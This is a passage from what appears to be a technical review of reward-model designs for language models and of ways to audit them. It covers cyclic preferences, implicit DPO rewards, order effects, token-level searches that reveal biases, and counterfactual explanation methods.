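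*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. The "voters" were measurements such as accuracy, running time and output length, each of which ranked the models, and the search covered every combination of three measurements. The result shows how readily cycles appear when criteria conflict. A human judge's criteria may well conflict too, but the study used no human preferences.

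None of these works measures how often people's preferences among language-model responses form cycles, and common ways of collecting data make the rate hard to find. A dataset with one pair per prompt can't show a cycle, because that takes at least three responses to the same prompt. A contractor who ranks several responses, as in the InstructGPT project, can't record a cycle even if they would have produced one in separate comparisons. A direct measurement would need many annotators to judge all three pairs among the same three responses. It should report the log-odds for each pair as well as the number of cycles, since a score can misstate which preference is strongest even when there is no cycle.

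## Experiments that train different reward designs on the same data

The mathematics limits what each design can express, but it doesn't predict how the designs differ after training on real preferences. Several experiments have changed the design while keeping the data and starting model the same. Most of them measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of unseen pairs in which a model puts the preferred response first. Ranking accurately doesn't necessarily make a model easy to inspect, but some of these experiments also show which properties of a response affect its reward.

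### Ratings against comparisons

When one reward model learns from ratings and another from comparisons, a difference between them may come from the data rather than the design. Wang and colleagues therefore collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct into each type of reward model and tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

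The best regression model, trained on helpfulness grades alone, scored 93.0. Training on comparisons with the plain Bradley–Terry loss gave 91.5, and so did the variant with a margin. A third loss, scaled Bradley–Terry, reached 92.7. It multiplies the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, $m$, which runs from one to three:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,m \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

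Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little if the loss uses all the information in them. The remaining gap of 0.3 points is too small to show that either design is better, particularly since they used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model.

The scaled loss changes what a score means. Suppose annotators slightly prefer the shorter answer in two similar pairs and strongly prefer the longer one in a third. The plain loss gives each pair equal weight, so the model learns to favour brevity. The scaled loss gives the strong preference three times the weight of a slight one, so the model learns to favour length. Someone who read the second model's score gaps as shares of annotators would wrongly conclude that most preferred the longer answer.

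Starting the scaled Bradley–Terry training from the finished regression model raised the score to 93.7. Wang and colleagues then moved the weights further in the same direction as this training and reached 94.1, the highest score among more than 140 models on the leaderboard on 1 October 2024. They later learned that 42 of their training prompts might overlap with the benchmark, and removing them lowered the 93.7 to 93.3. The combined model's scores also could no longer be read on the scale of the ratings. On RewardBench they ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and a response that scored −15 was as likely to be the worse of its pair as the better.

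The annotators also explained their choices, in about 100 words on average. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the explanations and found that 77.5% discussed helpfulness, 61.4% correctness, 23.6% length, and 1.4% whether a response matched the user's style or opinions. An auditor can read the explanations to learn what annotators said they valued, but a scalar model trains only on the choices.

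The team used the explanations to train a model that reads both responses, writes a justification and gives a verdict. It scored 88.1, while a version trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. Training on explanations therefore didn't improve accuracy here, although Wang and colleagues caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks, with loosely structured explanations. The verdict-only version is a pairwise-input preference model, and setting its score against the plain Bradley–Terry model's 91.5 is the closest this experiment comes to a direct comparison of pairwise and scalar designs. Wang and colleagues suspect that judging two responses together is harder than scoring them one at a time.

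They also trained policies on their best reward model with two different algorithms. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts where a GPT-4 model judges the responses, PPO raised the starting model's score from 55.7 to 58.6, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, raised it to 85.0. The two runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of responses drawn per prompt. But because both used the same reward model, even a perfect understanding of that model would not have been enough to predict either result.

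### Why an implicit reward depends on wording

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward head and an implicit reward with the same language model, comparisons and Bradley–Terry loss, and asked why the implicit reward often ranks responses less accurately. Their explanation starts from a single training step.

A step on one comparison moves the reward head's weights towards the winner's final hidden state, $h(x,y_w)$, and away from the loser's. If the hidden states themselves stay fixed, the score of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

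$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong order, and the angle brackets measure how well two vectors align. The new response gains if its hidden state is closer to the winner's than to the loser's. Hidden states tend to encode meaning, so teaching the model that "yes" beats "no" should also raise "certainly" above "nope".

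An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes. The model's last layer holds a separate vector for every token. If responses are one word long and the hidden states are fixed, a training step that favours "yes" over "no" changes the vectors for those two words but not those for "certainly" and "nope". Those last two words both start with an implicit reward of zero, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference. Training may change their probabilities, but by the same factor, so their rewards stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen words stays at 50%, however long training lasts.

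Longer responses can do worse than tie. Each token $a$ in the new response then interacts with each token $b$ in the winning response. Let $p$ be the policy's distribution over next tokens at the position of $a$, and $q$ its distribution at the position of $b$. The interaction has the coefficient

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v),$$

where the first term is one if the tokens are the same and zero otherwise. The contribution to the new response's reward is proportional to $\rho$ times the alignment of the hidden states at the two positions. Suppose that at both positions the policy gives "yes" and "certainly" a probability of 0.4 each and spreads the rest thinly. If the winner contains "yes", the coefficient is about 0.52 for another "yes" and −0.48 for "certainly". The two words compete for the same place in the sentence, so raising one lowers the other. For the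 losing response the signs are reversed, and a paraphrase of a rejected answer can gain reward.

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no", and trained four small language models to prefer agreement. This time they trained the whole network, so the hidden states could change too. Both designs ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the reward head was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the implicit reward had reversed the preference. An auditor who tried only the original wordings would conclude that training had favoured agreement in general.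 The test is extreme, since real training data contain far more than eight phrasings.

### Paraphrase, translation and a change of subject

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both designs on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of general prompts with GPT-4's judgements of the responses. They used six language models of one to eight billion parameters and repeated each run with three random seeds. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French and Spanish. Other tests changed the subject to mathematics or code. The averages were as follows.

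| Test set | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The reward head was more accurate on every version of UltraFeedback. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both designs by between six and seven points, and translation lowered the reward head's accuracy more than the implicit reward's. These figures alone don't show that the implicit reward is more sensitive to new wording. Razin and colleagues argue that even the responses in the original test set are worded differently from the training data, though they share its general character. That would explain why the implicit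 reward is already ten points less accurate on the original test set.

A second experiment supports their account more clearly. After training on 1,000 comparisons of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH, both designs reached 97% accuracy on unseen examples from the same source. On RewardBench's mathematics problems, which cover the same subject but look different as text, the reward head reached 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%, close to chance.

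The implicit reward did better on code in both experiments, and Razin and colleagues left the reason to future work. They ruled out two other explanations for the implicit reward's weakness on chat. The gap remained when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward, and when they gave the reward head the average of the response's hidden states instead of the last one.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found a smaller gap in an earlier comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained three language models on one preference dataset at a time and tested them on others. On unseen data from the training source, the two designs were equally good, with the explicit reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower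 on average and at most 7% lower.

The gap also affected policies. Lin and colleagues used each design to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO. The policy trained on the explicit model's labels ended with a length-corrected win rate of 13.9% against GPT-4, compared with 11.1% for the policy trained on implicit rewards.

The two studies had conflicting results when the subject changed. Lin and colleagues found the implicit reward weaker when prompts moved from Reddit posts to news articles, whereas Razin and colleagues found it stronger when they moved from chat to code. This may be because the first change stays within summarisation and the second is much larger. Lin and colleagues also used a different learning rate and number of passes over the data for each design, while Razin and colleagues used the same for both. The studies suggest that a reward head generalises better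 than an implicit reward to new wording on a familiar subject, but that neither design is better on every unfamiliar subject.

### Recognising an answer without being able to write it

Some researchers had suspected that implicit rewards rank answers poorly because a policy must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find.

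Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid route and one invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward ranked the valid route above the invalid one 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a reward head. But when the trained policy wrote a route for every network in the training and test sets, none of the routes was valid.

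This is possible because the implicit reward measures a change in probability relative to the reference policy. The policy can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ without multiplying the total probability of the correct answers by more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Suppose the reference policy writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.8, the factor is about 3,000, so the trained policy can meet the margin while answering correctly only about three times in a billion attempts.

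A high implicit reward therefore means that training made a response more likely relative to others, but the policy may still almost never produce it. Conversely, if the reference policy often produces flattering responses and preference training doesn't change how often, those responses will have an implicit reward near zero and remain common. An auditor who wants to know what the policy writes has to look at its probabilities or at samples. The same is true with a separate reward model, because its optimal policy also depends on the reference policy's probabilities.

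### A vector trained against a score

Zhang and colleagues compared their General Preference Model, which represents each response by a vector, with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same set of about 80,000 comparisons. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model as the base, the best vector version scored 82.3 on RewardBench and the Bradley–Terry model scored 74.9. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were closer, at 91.9 and 90.6.

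The vector model's ability to express cycles can't explain these gains directly, because each RewardBench prompt has only one pair of responses and a score can represent any single preference. The two designs also differ in other ways. The vector model fixes the length of each vector and uses the prompt to weight its coordinates, and either feature might have helped.

Zhang and colleagues tested cycles separately, with four artificial datasets built from UltraFeedback. In one, instruction-following beat honesty, honesty beat helpfulness, and helpfulness beat instruction-following. The vector model predicted 100% of the preferences in all four datasets, while the Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. They describe the Bradley–Terry result as similar to random guessing, but a scalar score can't do much better, because any ranking of three responses contradicts at least one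 of the three preferences in a cycle. This limits a scalar score to 66.7% on a test that includes all three pairs. The experiment confirms that the vector model can learn cycles when they are present.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with both reward models and compared them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo judges responses. They made 12 comparisons, covering three successive rounds, two sizes of reward model and two training algorithms. In all 12, the policy trained with the vector model had the higher win rate but also wrote longer responses, in one case 65% longer. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, the policy trained with the scalar model had the higher win rate in ten of the 12. The vector model apparently rewarded length more strongly than the scalar model did, and this was not evident from its higher score on RewardBench.

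### Order effects in models that read both responses

The General Preference Model's formula rules out order effects, but a pairwise-input model that reads two responses in sequence is susceptible to them. In a typical language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the model can use the first response when processing the second, but not the reverse. Developers often shuffle the order of responses during training, but Zhang and colleagues note that the output is still highly asymmetric.

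Recent measurements show that presentation order can strongly affect which answer a model chooses. In *FormalRewardBench* (2026), a test on machine-checkable mathematical proofs, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialised theorem prover, scored 94.9% and 9.8%, so it almost always chose whichever proof came first. Neither is a dedicated reward model, but *AesRM* (2026) reports the same problem in UniRM, a general pairwise reward model, which reversed its preference on 29.9% of video pairs in one benchmark and 10.4% in another when the videos were swapped.

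According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the effect is strongest when two responses are close in quality. Self-play probably produces many such pairs, since both responses come from the same policy or similar ones.

One remedy is to query the judge with the responses in both orders and average the two verdicts to obtain the reward, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. If a model gives response A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, A's average is 0.7 and B's is 0.3. The probabilities now sum to one, but each pair needs two queries instead of one. If the judge returns only a winner and its choice changes with the order, the average is 0.5 and the reward favours neither response.

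Training can also reduce inconsistency. The method in *ConsistRM* (2026) raised the consistency scores of reward models that judge in words by 1.4 to 5.3. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. In *FormalRewardBench*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the same answer in both orders 98.4% of the time, but its accuracy was zero.

If an auditor adds flattery to one response and always places that response first, a preference for the first position will look like a preference for flattery. This can't happen with a reward head that scores each response separately. Language models that grade responses against a written list of criteria have a related weakness, since the order of the criteria can affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing this order changed the top-ranked response on 15% to 41% of prompts.

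### What a direct test of inspectability would need

None of these experiments measured how well a person could inspect the designs. Wang and colleagues rank their models by interpretability, with the model that writes justifications first, regression second and Bradley–Terry last. This ranking is their own assessment, and they put the justification-writing model first only because it produces explanations.

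A direct test would train all four designs from the same language model, on the same responses. Ratings and comparisons are different kinds of labels, so the same annotators should supply both. The experimenters would also plant a few known preferences in the labels, such as a preference for answers that end with a question, so that auditors have something definite to find. The models would need to learn these preferences about equally well. Otherwise an auditor might miss one because the model never learned it, rather than because the design hid it.

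Each auditor would get the same tools and the same amount of computation, and would know $\beta$ and the reference policy. For the pairwise model, the auditor would also know the rival policy.

The experimenters could then score the three properties separately. For readability, auditors would estimate how strongly each model favours the planted feature. For attribution, they would identify what in the text or the network causes the preference. For prediction, they would forecast how often a policy trained on each signal shows the planted behaviour on new prompts. The experimenters would have to use the same algorithm and KL penalty to train policies on the scalar and pairwise signals, because PPO and REINFORCE produced very different results with a single reward model. Auditors of the DPO policy would have to forecast its behaviour from the preference data alone.

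## Tests of preference data and reward models from the outside

An auditor can learn a lot about a reward model without looking inside it, either by reading the comparisons used to train it or by recording the scores it gives to responses. The comparisons show which responses annotators chose, while the scores reflect what the model learned from those choices and any preferences it acquired in earlier training.

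### Reading the comparisons

A Bradley–Terry reward model, a pairwise-input preference model and a DPO policy can all learn from the same comparisons, so an auditor can inspect the data equally well for all three. For DPO, inspecting the data is the only audit available before training.

The main difficulty is that two responses usually differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which difference decided the choice (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026, *From Weights to Words*). Earlier studies picked an attribute in advance, such as length, and tested whether annotators favoured it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead extracts the attributes from the data using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a long list of numbers as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

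*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* takes the same approach. The method turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. An autoencoder then breaks the embeddings into features, and a selection step keeps those that predict which response annotators chose. In six widely used RLHF datasets, five to ten features accounted for much of the preference signal.

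A feature starts as a direction in a space of numbers, so it needs a description in words. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which closely follows the procedure of Movva and colleagues, gives a language model the five pairs on which a feature is strongest and asks it to describe how the responses in each pair differ. A second language model then reads 100 other pairs and picks the response in each that better fits the description. The description is kept only if those picks agree with the feature more often than chance would explain.

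Movva and colleagues distinguish between the preferences a dataset can measure and those its annotators express. If no pair in a dataset differs in humour, for example, the dataset can't show whether annotators like jokes. They found that Reddit users favour jokes and informality, while annotators of two other datasets, HH-RLHF and PRISM, disfavour them. Users of LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the labels and observed the effect.

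A dataset-wide average can hide where a preference applies. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) groups the data by topic and measures which response features the labels reward or penalise within each group. It keeps only effects that have the same sign in two separate halves of the data. An auditor can then check, for example, whether annotators reward a cautious tone everywhere or only on medical questions.

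A feature can be correlated with a preference without causing it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) gives this caution about its own results, but adds that language models acting as judges can learn to rely on such features anyway. For example, if annotators reward accuracy and accurate answers happen to contain more citations, a reward model might learn to reward citations even though no annotator cared about them. Anyone auditing the training signal therefore has reason to list correlated features as well as causal ones, then test which ones the model uses.

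Plain-language descriptions also let people correct what has been inferred about their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in experiments on moral dilemmas (450 participants) and film choices (449 participants). Their method identified preference dimensions, described them in words and let participants edit the inferred profile. Steering a preference model towards these dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and the participants' edits improved them further. The tasks were much simpler than judging long chatbot responses, but the results show that edits to a readable description can add information that the original choices did not contain.

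### Shortcuts written as code

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) look for a narrower kind of feature. They show a language model examples without their labels and ask it to propose surface patterns, such as "contains more than five list items", each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. The code runs on every example, so nobody has to judge whether the pattern is present. They test each pattern's association with the label on one part of the data, correct for the many tests, and keep only the patterns whose association reappears in a second part.

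They applied this to RewardBench 2, a preference benchmark with six subsets. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals predicted the label with a precision of 1.00, and the odds of that label were 161 times higher when the pattern was present. In the focus subset, length and formatting were associated with rejected responses. Markdown headers were informative in the factuality subset, as was a teacherly opening in the mathematics subset. In the precise instruction-following subset, none of the 95 candidate patterns was retained.

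Ravuru and Srivastava describe these patterns as known reward-model biases, but they tested no reward model at this stage, so they found the patterns only in the benchmark's labels. Some may not be shortcuts, since refusing a dangerous request may be what makes a response better.

Experiments on text classifiers show that a model may not rely on every pattern in a dataset. Researchers found ten patterns in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, then edited each pattern out of the examples to see whether the classifiers' predictions changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. One pattern with an odds ratio of about 10 had no reliable effect on either classifier. An auditor therefore has to query a reward model to find out whether it uses a pattern.

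### Scoring every one-word answer

Querying a scalar reward model takes so little compute that an auditor can score every possible single-token answer to a prompt. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) call this exhaustive token search in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. The researchers then sorted the tokens by score and examined the highest and lowest.

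They did this for ten of the leading open reward models on RewardBench, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. The one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" first, and its highest-ranked words also included "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. The Gemma model's lowest-ranked entries were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of code.

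More worryingly, the Llama model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, and the Gemma model ranked a word for Black people near the bottom of its list. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in rejected training examples. They did not trace the scores to the data, which developers often document poorly, but an audit of the comparisons could test this.

Asking for the "worst thing ever" did not simply reverse the ranking. Code fragments scored badly on both questions, while "sonder", "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both. A high score therefore reflects both how well a token suits the prompt and a general bias towards certain kinds of answer. An auditor who asks only one of the two questions can't separate these effects. After allowing for whether a word was positive or negative, Christian and colleagues also found that more common words scored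 significantly higher in five of the ten models on the "greatest" question and in eight on the "worst" question.

Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with people using 1.8 million comparisons from 12,515 users of EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose which of two things they rank higher. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement averaged 0.29 between a model and the human ranking and 0.55 between two models. Among more than 7,000 items, the volunteers ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The volunteers were not a representative sample and saw images as well as words, so the human ranking is only a rough reference. The comparison between models doesn't depend on that ranking, and their disagreement means that an audit of one reward model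 doesn't carry over to another that performs similarly on a benchmark.

The method's main weakness is that it scores one-word answers, which are unlike normal responses. A lone code fragment, like the unfinished sentences that Lambert fed to a reward model, is well outside the training data, and its score may have little bearing on how the model treats code in a full reply. The highest-scoring tokens also don't predict the policy's answer. When Christian and colleagues put the same question to fine-tuned language models, the most likely tokens tended to be common ones such as "The" and "A". The search also ignores what the reference policy is likely to write, which affects the policy's training.

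Longer answers are too numerous to test exhaustively, so Christian and colleagues adapted an algorithm that repeatedly swaps one token for another, using the reward model's gradients to choose promising swaps. This requires access to the model's internals and can miss the highest-scoring answer. For the smallest Gemma model, it found an ungrammatical string praising "authentic Love" that scored 9.7, about twice the highest one-word score on the similar "greatest" question. The results resembled the one-word findings in several ways, with code at the bottom and answers that stressed subjectivity near the top, but these strings are no closer to ordinary prose than single words are.

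### Preferences inherited from the base model

The contrast between "LOVE" and "freedom" came from a single prompt. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026) tested it with 54 prompts of varied wording, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They used two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The Big Two covers agency (individual goals and achievement) and communion (relationships with others). The Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

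The comparison used the median rank of the words in each category for each of ten leading reward models. With a prompt for the best thing, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and ranked communion words lower. With a prompt for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.40–0.43, meaning that the averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to medium.

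These preferences are relative, since both families favoured communion over agency but the Gemma models did so more strongly. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Llama models had on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while the Gemma models had five communion words and no agency words.

The results on the second list were less clear. On the positive prompts, Llama models ranked authority and fairness words higher, and Gemma models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference for care reversed on the negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both kinds of prompt. A model that ranks authority words higher on both may favour the words themselves, so this isn't good evidence that it values authority.

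Comparing ten reward models from different developers can't isolate the effect of the base model, because the models also differ in other ways. For instance, three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models had more than eight billion. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from a two-billion-parameter Gemma and a three-billion-parameter Llama, using the same data, settings and Bradley–Terry loss for both. They used either about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback.

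In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. The source of the data had little effect on the gap, but the gap became small with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A third base model, Qwen, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did, and its gap from the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons.

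Christian and colleagues also examined two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons and found a large gap between them too. Their developer had added a loss term to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which could also have preserved the base model's preferences. The tests during training used a single prompt, and the controlled runs covered only small models. Within these limits, the results show that more preference data can reduce an inherited difference, but that no fixed amount is sure to remove it.

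The differences were present before any reward training. The instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they assigned to agency and communion words, and so did the versions that had only been pretrained. An auditor who read only the preference comparisons would therefore miss part of what the reward model rewards.

### Searching an implicit reward

Christian, Kirk and colleagues noted in 2025 that DPO gives up an explicit reward model that people can inspect. The 2026 work offers a partial substitute, the implicit reward, whose formula works for any two language models. If $p$ and $q$ are a token's probabilities under the first and second models, one can compute $\beta \log (q/p)$ for every token and sort the results, as when searching a scalar reward model.

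The raw log-ratio fails in practice because of tokens that neither model would write. Suppose "Freedom" rises from a probability of 0.2 to 0.6, while a meaningless code fragment rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion. The log-ratio is 1.1 for "Freedom" and 6.9 for the fragment, so the fragment comes out on top. Christian and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

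$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

This is the *mixture-weighted log-ratio*. In the example it gives 0.44 for "Freedom" and about 0.000000003 for the fragment.

Christian and colleagues tested whether the mixture-weighted log-ratio finds real changes by fine-tuning Gemma to answer with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then compared eight measures on nine prompts held out from training. With the prompt format used in training, the mixture-weighted log-ratio and three other measures ranked all ten words in the top ten. With a different format, the mixture-weighted log-ratio tied for best with a version weighted only by $q$. They preferred the mixture because swapping the two models exactly reverses its ranking.

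They then compared a Gemma model with a Llama model. On the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" gained the most from Gemma to Llama, and only a formatting symbol lost more than "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models they tried, which ranged from one to 70 billion parameters. None of these pairs was a DPO policy and its reference, although the formula applies unchanged to such a pair.

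The weighting gives a tiny score to a response whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, even though its implicit reward is large. This suits an auditor who wants to know how the models' typical answers differ. An auditor looking for rare and dangerous behaviour would also need the raw log-ratio and some other way to filter out junk responses.

### What an exhaustive search costs

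Suppose an auditor wants to rank 100,000 one-token answers to a prompt. A scalar reward model needs 100,000 scores. A pairwise-input model that compares every pair needs

$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 99{,}999}{2} \approx 5 \text{ billion}$$

comparisons, and twice as many to check for order effects. At 1,000 network runs a second, the scalar search would take under two minutes and the pairwise search about 58 days.

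| Method | Network runs | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 100,000 | A complete ranking |
| Pairwise-input model, every pair | 5 billion | Every comparison, including cycles |
| Pairwise-input model, 100 sampled opponents | 10 million | Estimated win rates against the opponents' source |
| Pairwise-input model, one fixed opponent | 100,000 | A ranking against that opponent |
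| Separate vectors, as in the General Preference Model | 100,000 | Every comparison, after simple arithmetic |
| Implicit reward, one-token answers | 2 | A complete ranking of log-ratios |

Testers can learn something useful without making all five billion comparisons. If they compare each answer with 100 opponents drawn at random from a policy, the standard error of its estimated win rate is at most five percentage points. That is precise enough to find answers that the model strongly favours, but not to order those near the top. Using a single fixed opponent reduces the computation to that of a scalar model, though cyclic preferences would again make the ranking depend on the opponent. A knockout tournament needs only 99,999 comparisons to produce a winner, but if preferences are cyclic, the winner can depend on the draw.

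The General Preference Model, which turns each response into a vector, avoids most of the expense. Its log-odds are simple products of coordinates, so the auditor can also find an answer's average log-odds against any number of opponents from the average of their vectors:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (a_i b_j - b_i a_j) = a_i \bar b - b_i \bar a.$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the opponents' average coordinates in the two-coordinate case. The average log-odds gives a quick first ranking, but it is not the same as a win rate.

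An implicit reward takes the least computation to search when answers are one token long. A language model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens in a single run, so the auditor can score every answer with one run of the policy and one of the reference model. This advantage disappears with full responses, because each candidate needs a run through both models. Scoring 100,000 candidates takes 200,000 runs, twice as many as for a scalar model with a network of the same size.

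### Changing one attribute at a time

An auditor can learn how a reward model treats normal responses by using a counterfactual test, which changes one attribute of a real response and holds everything else fixed. The test takes about the same amount of work for either design, since a scalar model scores each version once and a pairwise-input model can compare the two versions once in each order. The result is harder to interpret with an implicit reward, because Razin and colleagues' experiments suggest that the edit's exact wording may affect the reward as much as the attribute does.

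*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose the attributes. The language model reads a prompt and two responses that a scalar reward model has scored, and writes short explanations such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context". The researchers first train it to imitate explanations written by GPT-4o, then sample several explanations for each pair and test them.

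A language model first checks that the behaviour named in an explanation is clearly present in the higher-scored response and absent or much weaker in the lower-scored one, and quotes the passages that show it. Any explanation that fails this check is discarded. For each remaining explanation, a language model uses the quoted passages as a guide to edit the responses. One edit adds the behaviour to the lower-scored response, which should raise its score, and another removes it from the higher-scored response, which should lower its score. An explanation that passes both tests becomes a preferred example for a round of DPO on the explainer, and the rejected examples come from explanations that don't pass both.

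He and colleagues evaluated three explainers on 300 new response pairs for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. They compared the explainers with GPT-4o and with an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed both tests.

| Reward model | Fixed list of attributes | GPT-4o | Best trained explainer |
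|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21.1 | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 23.1 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19.2 | 38.1 | 45.3 |

The trained explainers did best on all three reward models, but more than half of their explanations failed at least one of the two tests. The tests are fairly lenient, since even a small change in the right direction counts as a success. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about a quarter of the explanations would pass both.

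The explanations were much better at predicting which response the reward model had scored higher. For FsfairX, the best explainer's explanations were right 91.6% of the time. An explanation can therefore reliably predict the higher-scoring response without including the reason it scored higher, just as a citation count might identify the more accurate answer.

Changing one attribute of an answer without changing others is also difficult. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scored answer is muddled about whether they can. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. The edit was meant to add directness, but it also added a clear and correct answer. Two language models, one of which had written the edits, rated them above nine out of ten on average for making only the intended change. He and colleagues report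 no human ratings of the edits.

Another example gives a successful explanation. A user asks for the value of $v$ in $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is −1. One response works through several steps and arrives at 24, while the other simply gives 4. RM-Mistral-7B scored the first at 4.8 and the second at 2.4. Removing the step-by-step working from the first lowered its score by 3.6. Showing the steps evidently raises the score substantially even when the result is wrong.

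From 50 response pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six potential biases:

- padding an answer with repetition
- polished or prestigious wording
- restating the user's own details
- adding loosely related uses
- overconfident phrasing
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

He and colleagues then added these features to rejected responses in a preference dataset and trained the reward models further on the result. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial features, accuracy for RM-Mistral-7B rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations. The targeted data had a clearer advantage on a second test, JudgeBiasBench, where it raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5% and ordinary data raised it to 70.1%. They did not train a policy on the corrected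 reward models.

### Attributes that nobody thought of

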